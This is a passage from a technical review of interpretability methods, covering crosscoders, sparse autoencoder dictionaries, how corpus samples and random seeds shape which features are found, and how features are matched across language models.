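A standard crosscoder trained on the same pair of models produced few extreme scores. The 500 features most skewed towards Llama had a median relative decoder norm (Llama's share of the total length) of 0.88, and the 500 most skewed towards Qwen had a median of 0.17. With cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95, most of these features would not count as exclusive to either model. The two designs explained the same fraction of variance (0.817) and had almost identical label scores, so the usual quality measures would not have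 distinguished them.

A reserved feature's relative decoder norm is 0 or 1 by construction, so it is no evidence of exclusivity. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore needed a test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder:

1. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's.
2. They used the map to translate a feature's direction into the second model.
3. They added the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated one to the second's, and had both models answer ordinary prompts.
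4. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were, from 1 (different) to 5 (identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

Reserved features most often scored 5, meaning that their effect did not carry over. The standard crosscoder's most extreme features mostly scored near either 5 or 1. Those near 5 are the best evidence here of exclusive features that the usual cut-offs would have missed. However, the researchers checked only 25 of the ratings by hand and scored only interpretable features with a clear effect on behaviour. A shared feature would also score 5 if the linear map was too poor in that direction to translate it.

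They had stronger evidence for a few features. One feature reserved for Qwen controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one reserved for Llama controls claims of American exceptionalism. Across 30 prompts per feature, steering had a large effect in the model the feature was reserved for and almost none in the other. In a second comparison, they found a feature they had not been looking for, which makes GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests for copyrighted material. They stress that most of the reserved features do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

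Jiralerspong and Bricken also use "exclusive" in a narrow sense. Llama has presumably learned the Communist Party's positions, but it has no matching direction that controls its answers in the same way. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. Since people wrote the political arguments in question, both features are plausibly exclusive under (c), the comparison of independently trained models, and still learned from human text.

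The method may be less useful under (b), the comparison with a base model. In preliminary experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions, the researchers found "mirror features", where each model gets its own version of what looks like the same feature. This resembles latent decoupling, and reserved places create more opportunities for it.

### When one direction dominates

Delisle and Tan's dominant direction, which can hold nearly all the variance in a model's activations, also affects crosscoders. They trained crosscoders with 8,192 features on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B. Two of the pairs are controls with no exclusive concepts. For each pair, they measured how many of the 50 features most important for reconstruction recur when the seed changes. They then repeated this, removing the dominant direction from the activations before training and adding it back to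 the reconstruction afterwards. The last column gives the features exclusive to either side (a relative decoder norm below 0.1 or above 0.9) under the summed penalty, at the strongest of three settings.

| Pair of activations | Top 50 that recur, standard | Top 50 that recur, direction removed | Exclusive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 and an identical copy | 2.7% | 91.3% | None |
| Layer 12 and a copy with the dominant component doubled | 3.7% | 83.0% | None |
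| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 93.0% | 0.02% and 1.07% |
| Layer 12 at training step 71,000 and at the end | 2.7% | 93.0% | 0.10% and 0.02% |

If the dominant direction is left in, almost all of the most important features are products of the seed. A researcher who sorts features by importance and classifies the top ones by their scores would mostly be classifying artifacts of one training run. Removing a random direction instead made no real difference, nor did rescaling each side's outputs separately.

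The training method determined whether there were any exclusive features. The summed penalty produced some for the last two pairs. TopK and a penalty on the joint length of the two decoders produced none for any pair. That result is correct for the two controls, but for the two checkpoints these methods could have missed some, since Bayazit and colleagues found features that appear late in pretraining.

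The numbers under the summed penalty also depend heavily on the penalty's weight. At the weakest setting, 13% of the features were exclusive to the earlier checkpoint, and at the strongest, 0.10% were. But the weakest setting left more than 2,400 features active per token, which is hardly sparse. Complete shrinkage alone would produce more exclusive features as the penalty grows, so the observed decrease suggests that competition for places has a larger effect here. These counts come from a single seed.

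A dominant direction could also make an exclusive feature look shared. Suppose a feature's chat decoder has length 1 along a concept that the base model lacks, and both decoders also have length 0.5 along the dominant direction. The chat decoder's total length is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12 and the base decoder's is 0.5, so the score is 1.12 / 1.62 = 0.69 instead of 1. Delisle and Tan did not report whether removing the direction changes the number of exclusive features, so this effect is still a conjecture.

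The size of the problem varies between models. The dominant direction accounts for 78% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, the model that Minder and colleagues studied. Ordinary autoencoders trained on that model did not have this problem with their most important features. Leaving out the first token of each text reduces the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded any activation more than twice as long as the median in its batch, because some in Qwen3-8B were ten times as long.

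### Errors and checks

No single check catches every error. Latent scaling tests whether features that score as exclusive really are, but finding exclusive features that training merged or left out requires training another crosscoder.

| Error | Cause | Direction | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage | The length penalty removes a short but useful base decoder | Shared feature looks exclusive | Error ratio of 0.2 or more |
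| Latent decoupling | Two exclusive features cost no more than one shared feature | Shared feature looks exclusive | Reconstruction ratio of 0.5 or more, or a base-only feature with nearly the same direction |
| Old concept in a new context | The chat model uses an existing direction on other tokens | Inherited concept looks new | Search for the direction among the base model's features on other text |
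| Competition for places | Joint training rewards features that serve both models | Exclusive feature looks shared or is missing | Retrain with reserved features, then test whether their effects transfer |
| Filling reserved places | The researcher fixes the number of exclusive features in advance | Shared feature looks exclusive | Transfer test, and a search for a mirror feature in the other model's group |
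| Dominant direction | A few huge activations hold most of the variance | Seed-dependent features get arbitrary scores, and exclusive ones may look shared | Retrain with the direction removed, and with another seed |

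## How the corpus sample changes the features found

All the comparisons so far depend on the text that researchers ran through the models. When researchers learn a dictionary, a concept that is rare in the corpus sample will probably get no feature. When they interpret a feature, often using a different sample, they can find only the meanings that appear in that sample. At either stage, they can mistake an accident of sampling for a difference between two models.

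### Why rare concepts get no feature

Suppose a concept is present on a share p of all tokens, independently from one token to the next. A sample of N tokens then misses it with probability

P(miss) = (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If the concept occurs on one token in 100 million and the sample has 100 million tokens, pN is 1 and the probability that the sample contains no instance of the concept is about 37%.

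Real concepts are spread less evenly. A document about a rare disease mentions it many times, and most other documents never do. If the concept's tokens come 100 to a document, the sample contains an average of only 0.01 documents about it, and the probability of missing it is e^(−0.01), or about 99%. A 95% chance of including the concept at least once would take 300 million tokens if the concept were spread evenly, and 30 billion if it comes 100 tokens to a document. The lack of a feature for the disease in the dictionary is therefore no evidence about the model, which may have been trained on trillions of tokens and may represent the disease well.

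A single occurrence of a concept is not enough for the dictionary to learn a feature for it either. If a concept is present on a fraction p of tokens, and its feature reduces the squared error by g on each of them, the feature lowers the average loss by p × g. Features compete for a limited number of places in the dictionary on the basis of this reduction. A feature for a concept on one token in a thousand with g = 1 lowers the average loss ten times as much as one for a concept on one token in a million with g = 100. Templeton and colleagues expected that a dictionary would need about a billion active features before it included one for a concept found once in a billion tokens.

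The "polite refusal" feature from the earlier example was active on 1 token in 100,000 of human writing and 1 in 500 of chatbot replies, or 1,000 and 200,000 tokens in samples of 100 million tokens each. Suppose the base model and the chat model have the same feature. If a researcher trains the base dictionary on human writing and the chat dictionary on chatbot replies, the feature is 200 times more useful to the chat dictionary. She could easily find it only there and conclude that assistant training created it.

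### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a mathematical account of which features a dictionary of limited size will learn. They assume that a model has a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that each activation is a weighted sum of a few of them. Number these features from the most common in the text to the rarest, and let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active. A dictionary with m features then recovers feature i if

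pᵢ ≥ C × T(m), where T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …

T(m) is the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. The constant C depends on how close a match we require, but not on dictionary size.

For example, if pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², the tail T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition becomes i ≤ √(m/C). If C were 1, a dictionary with 10,000 features would be guaranteed to recover the 100 most common ones, and guaranteeing ten times as many would require a dictionary 100 times as large. Dictionaries in the researchers' simulations recovered a much larger share than this guarantees.

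The frequencies in this condition are properties of the text, not the model, so one model with one set of features will yield different dictionaries on web pages and on chat transcripts. The theorem applies to the whole distribution the text comes from, so the limit it describes would remain even with unlimited text. A finite sample may also miss some concepts.

The theorem also assumes that the dictionary comes close to the best possible loss at about the right sparsity, and that any two features sometimes occur without each other. The sample in which every refusal contained an apology would violate the second assumption.

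To test the theory, Peng and colleagues used two text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five sets of text, including one with only Wikipedia-based datasets and one with none. Between any two dictionaries, 26% to 59% of the features matched, meaning their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. As a baseline, they used principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the data. At most 15% of the principal components matched, and typically only about 1% did.

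The dictionaries therefore capture something more stable than the variance of a particular dataset. But 41% to 74% of the features had no match, even though the model was the same. Different text can't be the only cause, since dictionaries trained on the same text also disagree. As the theory predicts, features that were common in both sets of text matched more often. The researchers did not test token activations in a base or chat model, where the percentages may differ.

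Some unmatched features probably mix several concepts. In one model's dictionary of 4,096 features, a single feature was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. A dictionary of 131,072 features had separate features for these. If two models both represent all three concepts, but the samples used to train their dictionaries cause the concepts to be mixed differently, a researcher may find no match for any of the mixed features and call them all model-specific.

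### How much text a dictionary needs

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for three models on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared them with dictionaries trained on 500 million. They paired the features of each small-sample dictionary with those of the large-sample one, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. For Gemma-2-2B, the table gives the share of features that had the same counterpart in both pairings, and the share that also reached a cosine similarity of 0.7 in both vectors.

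| Tokens | ReLU, same counterpart | ReLU, close match | BatchTopK, same counterpart | BatchTopK, close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction with dictionaries trained on 25 to 50 million tokens was already very close to that of dictionaries trained on 500 million. Most individual features would still change with more text, so reconstruction alone did not show that the sample was large enough. When a feature has no close match in the other dictionary, its nearest counterpart can respond to something quite different. In one poorly aligned pair, the small-sample feature was active on the word "average" and the large-sample feature on mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

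The two dictionaries may share features partly because both runs started from the same initialization. In two of the three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). This would be very unlikely if the runs had used different seeds.

It's also unclear how long the small-sample dictionaries trained. Ghosh and colleagues say the number of training steps was fixed, but also that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. Five million activations fill only about 2,400 such batches, compared with 244,000 for the full sample. If the smallest dictionaries trained for so few steps, some of their features may have differed because training was unfinished.

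In another respect, the test favored small samples, because the researchers kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each new stretch of text. Their 5 million tokens therefore came from as much text as the full 500 million. Someone who collects 5 million consecutive tokens will cover about a hundredth as many documents and miss far more of the concepts that appear mostly in a few documents.

They also compared random selection with a method that picks activations far from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens, this method raised the average length of the selected activations by 29%. Reconstruction got worse, but label scores were higher than with random selection in 79% of comparisons. So an unrepresentative sample can produce features that are easier to label.

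### Dictionaries for one domain

Researchers who need rare features from one field can use text from that field. They can train a new small dictionary on it, continue training a general dictionary, or train a small dictionary on what the general one fails to reconstruct:

target = x − x̂, where x̂ is the general dictionary's reconstruction

The last option leaves room for rare features because the general dictionary already covers the common ones. Continued training can improve reconstruction by slightly adjusting many existing features, so their top examples and labels hardly change.

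Specialised dictionaries are useful for finding features but risky for comparing models. One trained on a chat model's transcripts will probably contain many assistant features that the base model's general dictionary lacks. As with the reasoning features discussed earlier, a fair comparison needs the same kind of dictionary trained for the base model on the same transcripts.

### Text the model writes itself

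Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tried to train autoencoders without an outside corpus. They suspected that text unlike anything a model has learned leads autoencoders to find features the model doesn't have. They prompted each model with only the start-of-text token, had it generate about 100 million tokens or more, and trained TopK autoencoders on its activations over that text. For comparison, they also trained autoencoders on the Pile and on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They trained each dictionary, which had between 12,288 and 18,432 features, with two seeds.

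To estimate how many features were spurious, they ran the models on random sequences of tokens and counted the features that were active on more than 10% of them:

fake feature ratio = features active on more than 10% of random tokens / all features

The paper reports this ratio as a percentage. The table below converts it to a number of features per dictionary, which may not be a whole number because the ratios are averages over seeds. The table also gives the share of features that recurred when only the seed changed, where the paper reports it.

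| Model | Fake, own text | Fake, Pile | Fake, FineWeb | Recurring, own text | Recurring, Pile | Recurring, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 14.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 55.5 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 71.5% | – | – |
| Pythia-2.8B | 71.5 | 68.5 | 67.0 | 29.1% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100.0 | 104.5 | 110.5 | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
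| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The model's own text gave the fewest fake features in five of the seven models, but the largest difference was only 22 features in a dictionary of 16,384. Cho and colleagues explain the two exceptions by saying that Pythia was trained on the Pile, so web text already resembles its training data. That may be right, although FineWeb gave slightly fewer fake features than the Pile itself.

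Self-generated text did not make the features more stable than web text. It gave the lowest share of recurring features in four of the five models with a comparison, and GPT-2 was the exception. Its results were better when compared with three collections of instructions and answers, which are unlike most of Pythia's training data. For Pythia-2.8B, 29% of features recurred with the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% with the instruction collections. For Pythia-1.4B, two of the three collections matched the model's own text at 71%. Text written by the other Pythia model gave lower shares than the model's own text (23% for Pythia-2.8B and 69% for Pythia-1.4B). Small differences like these are weak evidence because there were only two seeds per dictionary.

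The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the reconstructed activations, for tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Dictionaries trained on the model's own text gave the highest accuracy in 12 of 18 cases, though some margins were very small, such as 68.89% against 68.88%.

The fake feature ratio counts features that are active very often on random tokens, which are not necessarily fake. A real feature for "this text is unpredictable" would be counted. Heimersheim's imagined feature for Wikipedia's citation syntax, which exists only because of the corpus sample, would not be counted, because random tokens almost never form a citation. Cho and colleagues did not examine individual features, so they can't tell how many of the ones they counted are spurious.

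Their method would prevent the Wikipedia artefact, though, because a model that never learned the syntax is unlikely to write it. But self-generated text has its own bias. Rare concepts remain rare, and the sampling formula still applies, with p as the share of tokens on which the model writes about the concept unprompted. The samples also had a narrow range of opening tokens, which covered 21% of GPT-2's vocabulary and only 0.4% of Gemma's. Cho and colleagues suggest varying the openings more or sampling more randomly.

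A model also has to understand things it seldom writes. A chat model's feature for recognising harmful requests is useful when it reads the user's messages, but a sample of the assistant's own prose may contain few such requests, so the feature could be missed. The experiments did not include chat or reasoning models, so we don't know how serious this problem is.

Training each dictionary on its own model's text also makes it harder to compare two models. If the base model writes web pages and the chat model writes advice, the two dictionaries will differ even if the models have identical features. A fairer design would pool the text from both models, add human writing, and run both models on all of it.

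### One neuron, several meanings

Sampling can mislead researchers even when the feature itself is real. Bolukbasi and colleagues described an early case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied neurons, which are single coordinates of a model's activations, in BERT, a 2018 Google language model. They read the sentences that activated a neuron most, much as researchers now do with features, and repeated this on several corpora. A neuron could seem to represent one simple concept on one corpus and a different concept on another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each corpus covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

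Sparse autoencoders were meant to yield features with fewer meanings than neurons have, but researchers still interpret these features by reading the examples that activate them most. Suppose a feature activates at 9 on legal disclaimers, 6 on polite refusals and 3 on other apologies. In chat transcripts with no legal text, the top 20 examples are all refusals, so a researcher would label the feature "polite refusal". In a collection of contracts, they are all disclaimers. A researcher who labels a chat model's features on transcripts and a base model's features on web pages could give the same feature two different names and conclude that the models don't share it.

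The sample can also make different features look shared. If one model has a feature for refusals and another has one for apologies, the two will get the same label on transcripts where every refusal contains an apology.

### Features that miss part of their concept

A feature's top examples show where it activates, but not where it fails to activate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such failures without relying on labels (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*). For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

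They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but some with high-scoring labels did not. Of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples, so the quality of the new passages does not explain the failures.

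Larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average. Those with about 65,000 features scored 0.92 to 0.94, and those with a million scored 0.85 to 0.87. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a broad feature, such as "math", stays inactive where a narrower one, such as "algebra", is active. Enlarging a dictionary to catch rare concepts may therefore produce features that cover each concept less completely.

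This matters for any test that matches features by when they are active. Suppose two models have the same rare concept, and each model's dictionary has a feature that is active on a random half of the passages that contain the concept. When one feature is active, the other is active only half the time, so their correlation is about 0.5. A researcher who requires a correlation of at least 0.7 would classify both features as model-specific.

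The 6% figure covers only fairly common features. Tian and colleagues needed 15 examples of each feature from 2 million tokens, so a feature had to be active on at least roughly one token in 130,000. The invented refusal feature, active on one token in 100,000 of human writing, would only just qualify. They also shortened the examples and dropped features that were no longer active, which removed many that depend on longer context. Of the 10,000 features they sampled, 2,061 remained.

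### Labels across languages and scripts

A label such as "political leaders" implies that the feature is active on political leaders in any language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this on Gemma-3-27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without loss, so any difference in feature activity between the two versions must come from the script, not the meaning or wording.

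Karne selected features whose labels described content and that were active at the end of both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation. The table shows how often these features were inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
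| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed the Serbian versions 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as the reworded English ones. One feature at that layer had the label "political leaders", which doesn't indicate any limit by language or script, but it was active on every version of a sentence about Hu and developing countries except the Serbian Cyrillic one.

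Part of the gap between languages comes from how the features were selected. Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian, which favours those languages. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. This bias doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, where the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin at layer 53.

Karne links the pattern to how common each form probably is in the model's training text. Serbian makes up about 0.25% of web pages, and most of it is probably in the Latin script. But the autoencoder also learned its dictionary from a corpus sample. If that sample contained little Cyrillic Serbian, the autoencoder could have learned poor activation rules for such text, even if the model represents the meaning well. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also treats each feature separately,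 so it may have missed another feature that covered the same content.

The models seem to have features that respond to meaning. Karne compared the features active on English sentences with those active on reworded Russian translations. On average, the features active in both made up 39% of those active in either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. But a test in one language can misclassify these features. If one model learned mostly from English and another mostly from Chinese, both might have a feature for political leaders that works best in the model's main language. On English text alone, the feature could seem to be missing from the model trained mostly on Chinese. Conversely, two features with the same label can look shared even though one is reliable in ten languages and the other in two.

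### Adding the missing text

The clearest case of a concept hidden by the sample comes from a method that doesn't learn a dictionary. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) stored 26 million activations from Gemma-2-9B, each with its surrounding text, from about 3,900 documents in the Pile. To interpret a new activation, a language model searches the database for similar ones without seeing the text that produced it. The model reads the text around the matches, names their common theme, subtracts that theme's direction and searches again.

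One test used summaries of bills from the US Congress, with the activations averaged over each summary. The search worked badly at first because the database held so little legal text that none of the activations it retrieved captured what the bills were about. After the researchers added a small number of other legal documents to it, the method performed well. The model and the activations they wanted to interpret stayed the same. Someone who stopped after the first attempt could have concluded that the model had no features for the subjects of these bills.

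Balasubramanian and Feizi describe a sparse autoencoder as a "lossy database", a compressed record of the activations it was trained on. If the training sample barely covered a subject, the only remedy is to retrain it. Their method found more of the main concepts in the bills than an existing autoencoder did, but they had added legal text after seeing their method fail and did not retrain the autoencoder on that text. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of missing text than about which method is better.

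Comparisons between models need the same precaution. If a search finds no sign of a concept in the base model, the researcher can calculate how common the concept could be and still be missing from the sample. A concept present in more than about 3/n of all documents would appear in a sample of n independent documents at least 95% of the time. For 3,900 documents, that threshold is about 1 in 1,300, and many of the subjects Congress legislates on are probably rarer than that in ordinary text.

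## Agreement across seeds and across models

In sense (c), a feature is shared if independently trained models have it too. The case for linking this comparison to human text goes roughly like this:

1. Models from different developers start from different random weights, and what they have in common is the human text they learned from.
2. A feature found in all of them is therefore best explained by that text.
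3. A feature found in only one of them is specific to that model.

Models have more in common than their training on human text. Nearly all of them are transformers, their tokenisers cut many words in the same places, and recent ones have probably also learned from chatbot transcripts. Researchers usually apply the same kind of autoencoder to all of them, so its biases could produce agreement. Two models could also share a feature for "Tuesday" without either having learned it, since untrained networks yield such features too. Assistants may also agree because they had similar training after the base stage.

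The last step has a different weakness. It assumes that if another model had the feature, a search would find it.

### Matching two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so feature 500 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 500 in another. If both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, researchers can compare feature directions by cosine similarity.

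The simplest rule matches each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several features can get the same partner. Suppose A1 has similarities of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has similarities of 0.85 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. Both are nearest to B1. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.2 for the alternative.

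Paulo and Belrose ran this algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both runs matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same results.

Directions in two different models can't be compared like this, because the models' coordinates are unrelated and often differ in number. Researchers instead run both models on the same text and correlate the feature activations:

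corr(f, g) = cov(f, g) / (σ_f σ_g)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a feature's activation over all tokens. If the tokenisers differ, researchers must first match stretches of identical text, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did.

Correlation compares when features are active and ignores their directions. It is also unreliable for rare features. If two features are each active only once in the sample and happen to be active on the same token, their correlation is 1. Picking the best match from tens of thousands of candidates makes such coincidences more likely.

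### The baseline from different seeds

Before concluding anything from a missing match between two models, we need to know how often features match when only the seed changes. In Paulo and Belrose's test on one layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of features matched.

Suppose that a second model has 90% of the first model's features, and that a search finds 30% of those and makes no false matches. Then 63% of the first model's features (0.9 × 0.7) are in the second model but go unmatched, and another 10% are unmatched because the second model lacks them. Only 10 of every 73 unmatched features, or about 14%, are specific to the first model.

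Searching several dictionaries for the second model helps only modestly. For Pythia-160M, 42% of features matched between two seeds. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. With these rates in the same example, searching eight dictionaries instead of one raises the share of unmatched features that are truly model-specific from 16% to 24%. As Paulo and Belrose added seeds, the number of unmatched features fell more and more slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

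A feature can have a good label and still not recur. One feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, well above the average of 0.72. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words.

Researchers therefore need two match rates, one between models and one between seeds of a single model. If 25% of features match between models and 30% between seeds, most of the failures to match between models come from the dictionaries. The autoencoders must have the same design and size in both comparisons, because features recur less in larger dictionaries than in smaller ones, and less with TopK designs than with ReLU designs. The autoencoders must also start from different seeds. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used a single seed for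 all of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, so agreement between its dictionaries for neighbouring layers may partly reflect their shared seed.

### Unstable features and the spaces they span

When a feature in one dictionary doesn't recur in another, the second dictionary may have missed that part of the activations or divided it differently. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

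The average was about 75%. About 52% of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries), and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder. Training on more text, up to ten billion tokens, reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their labels more often described word fragments. Removing them made little difference to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one.

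They also found that the unstable features of different dictionaries span similar regions of activation space. A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen:

| First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) |

Each set consists of three perpendicular directions that span the whole space, yet no similarity between directions from different sets exceeds 0.67. By the usual threshold, the dictionaries have no features in common.

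Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The dictionaries did recover the region those 20 occupied.

This restores part of the argument from agreement. Features in two dictionaries can match as a group even if none match individually, so a researcher who finds no match for a direction could still check whether it lies in the space spanned by the other dictionary's unstable features. If it does, that would show only that the other dictionary covers the region where a "polite refusal" feature could be, not that it has one.

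The check also needs its own baseline. The unstable features had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500, or 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a space that large. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that this mechanism accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

Their results are more helpful on whether the architecture causes features to recur. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although the labels could still score well. So passing text through an untrained transformer probably doesn't explain why so many of the trained model's features recur.

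Comparisons between models could reasonably start with the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and trained them briefly. The resulting dictionary was much more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations nearly as well.

### Similar feature spaces in 2024

In an early comparison between models, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) allowed that individual features might differ. They asked whether features relate to each other in similar ways across models, for example whether two features that are close together in one model are also close in another.

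They paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activation correlated most with its own. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs. They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining features with two measures:

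- *SVCCA* reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two sets, and averages those correlations.
- *RSA* calculates the distance between every two features within each model, then correlates the two lists of distances.

For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave a similarity score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the features at random. RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 with random pairing. Both scores are far above chance, but the lower RSA score suggests that the detailed arrangement of the features differs a good deal between the two models.

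The random pairings show that the matching finds more similarity than chance would produce, but not how similar two dictionaries for the same model would be, which is the baseline needed to judge similarity between models. The result also applies only to pairs that passed the filters, and requiring a shared word favours features tied to particular words. For the Gemma models, the correlations came from only 22,500 tokens, so the matches for many rare features can't have been reliable.

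The models were not very independent either. The method required a common tokeniser, and the main comparisons were within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. Models from one family usually have the same developer and probably share much of their training data.

### One dictionary for several models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains a single dictionary of 32,768 features shared by four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and 128 features are active at each position in the text. In half of the training steps, the four encoders jointly determine which features are active, and in the other half, one randomly selected encoder determines them for all four models. Each model's feature activations must help reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

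After training, each encoder independently selected its 128 features on text it hadn't seen. On average, all four selected 59 of the same features, compared with about 3 when the researchers shuffled the features among others of similar frequency. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance, while separate dictionaries explained 83.1%. The agreement hardly changed on Wikipedia text, which was not in the training sample.

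The researchers also measured how strongly a feature's activations correlate between models. For comparison, they took separately trained dictionaries and paired each feature in one with its best match in another.

| What they compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Single coordinates of different models, best match | 0.14 |
| Separate dictionaries for different models, best match | 0.43–0.45 |
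| Two dictionaries for Qwen3, different seeds, best match | 0.77 |
| The same SharedSAE feature in different models | 0.785 |

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, trained small networks to translate the activations of four models from different families into one common space and back, and then trained one sparse autoencoder on that space. It had the same number of features, 32 of them active at a time. On matched text, the overlap between two models' active features (features active in both, divided by features active in either) was between 0.59 and 0.61, which means they shared about 24 of the 32. Random selection would give about 0.001. A fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, was not used to train the autoencoder, but it reached the same overlap once they trained a translator for it.

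### Whether a dictionary built to be common is evidence

Neither overlap figure measures what share of features is common, because both methods train for agreement. SharedSAE's correlation between four different models is slightly higher than its correlation between two dictionaries for the same model, and it is hard to believe that four models resemble each other more than one model resembles itself. In an earlier, smaller version, removing the requirement to reconstruct other models lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three criteria for sharing.

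With Kim and colleagues' method, the autoencoder adds even less evidence. Part of the training makes the models' translations of the same text more similar. If two translations were identical, any dictionary, even one with random directions, would activate the same features for both. The overlap therefore mostly measures how well the translation works. The same objection applies to the OLMo result, because OLMo's translator was trained to match the average of the other four models.

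Kim and colleagues also selected the models in advance. They kept a model only if a linear map from its activation space into Llama's could pick out the matching text from 4,096 options more than half the time. The maps succeeded at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% of the time for those they rejected. Selecting models this way is reasonable for building a tool, but a study of whether features are universal has to include the models that don't fit.

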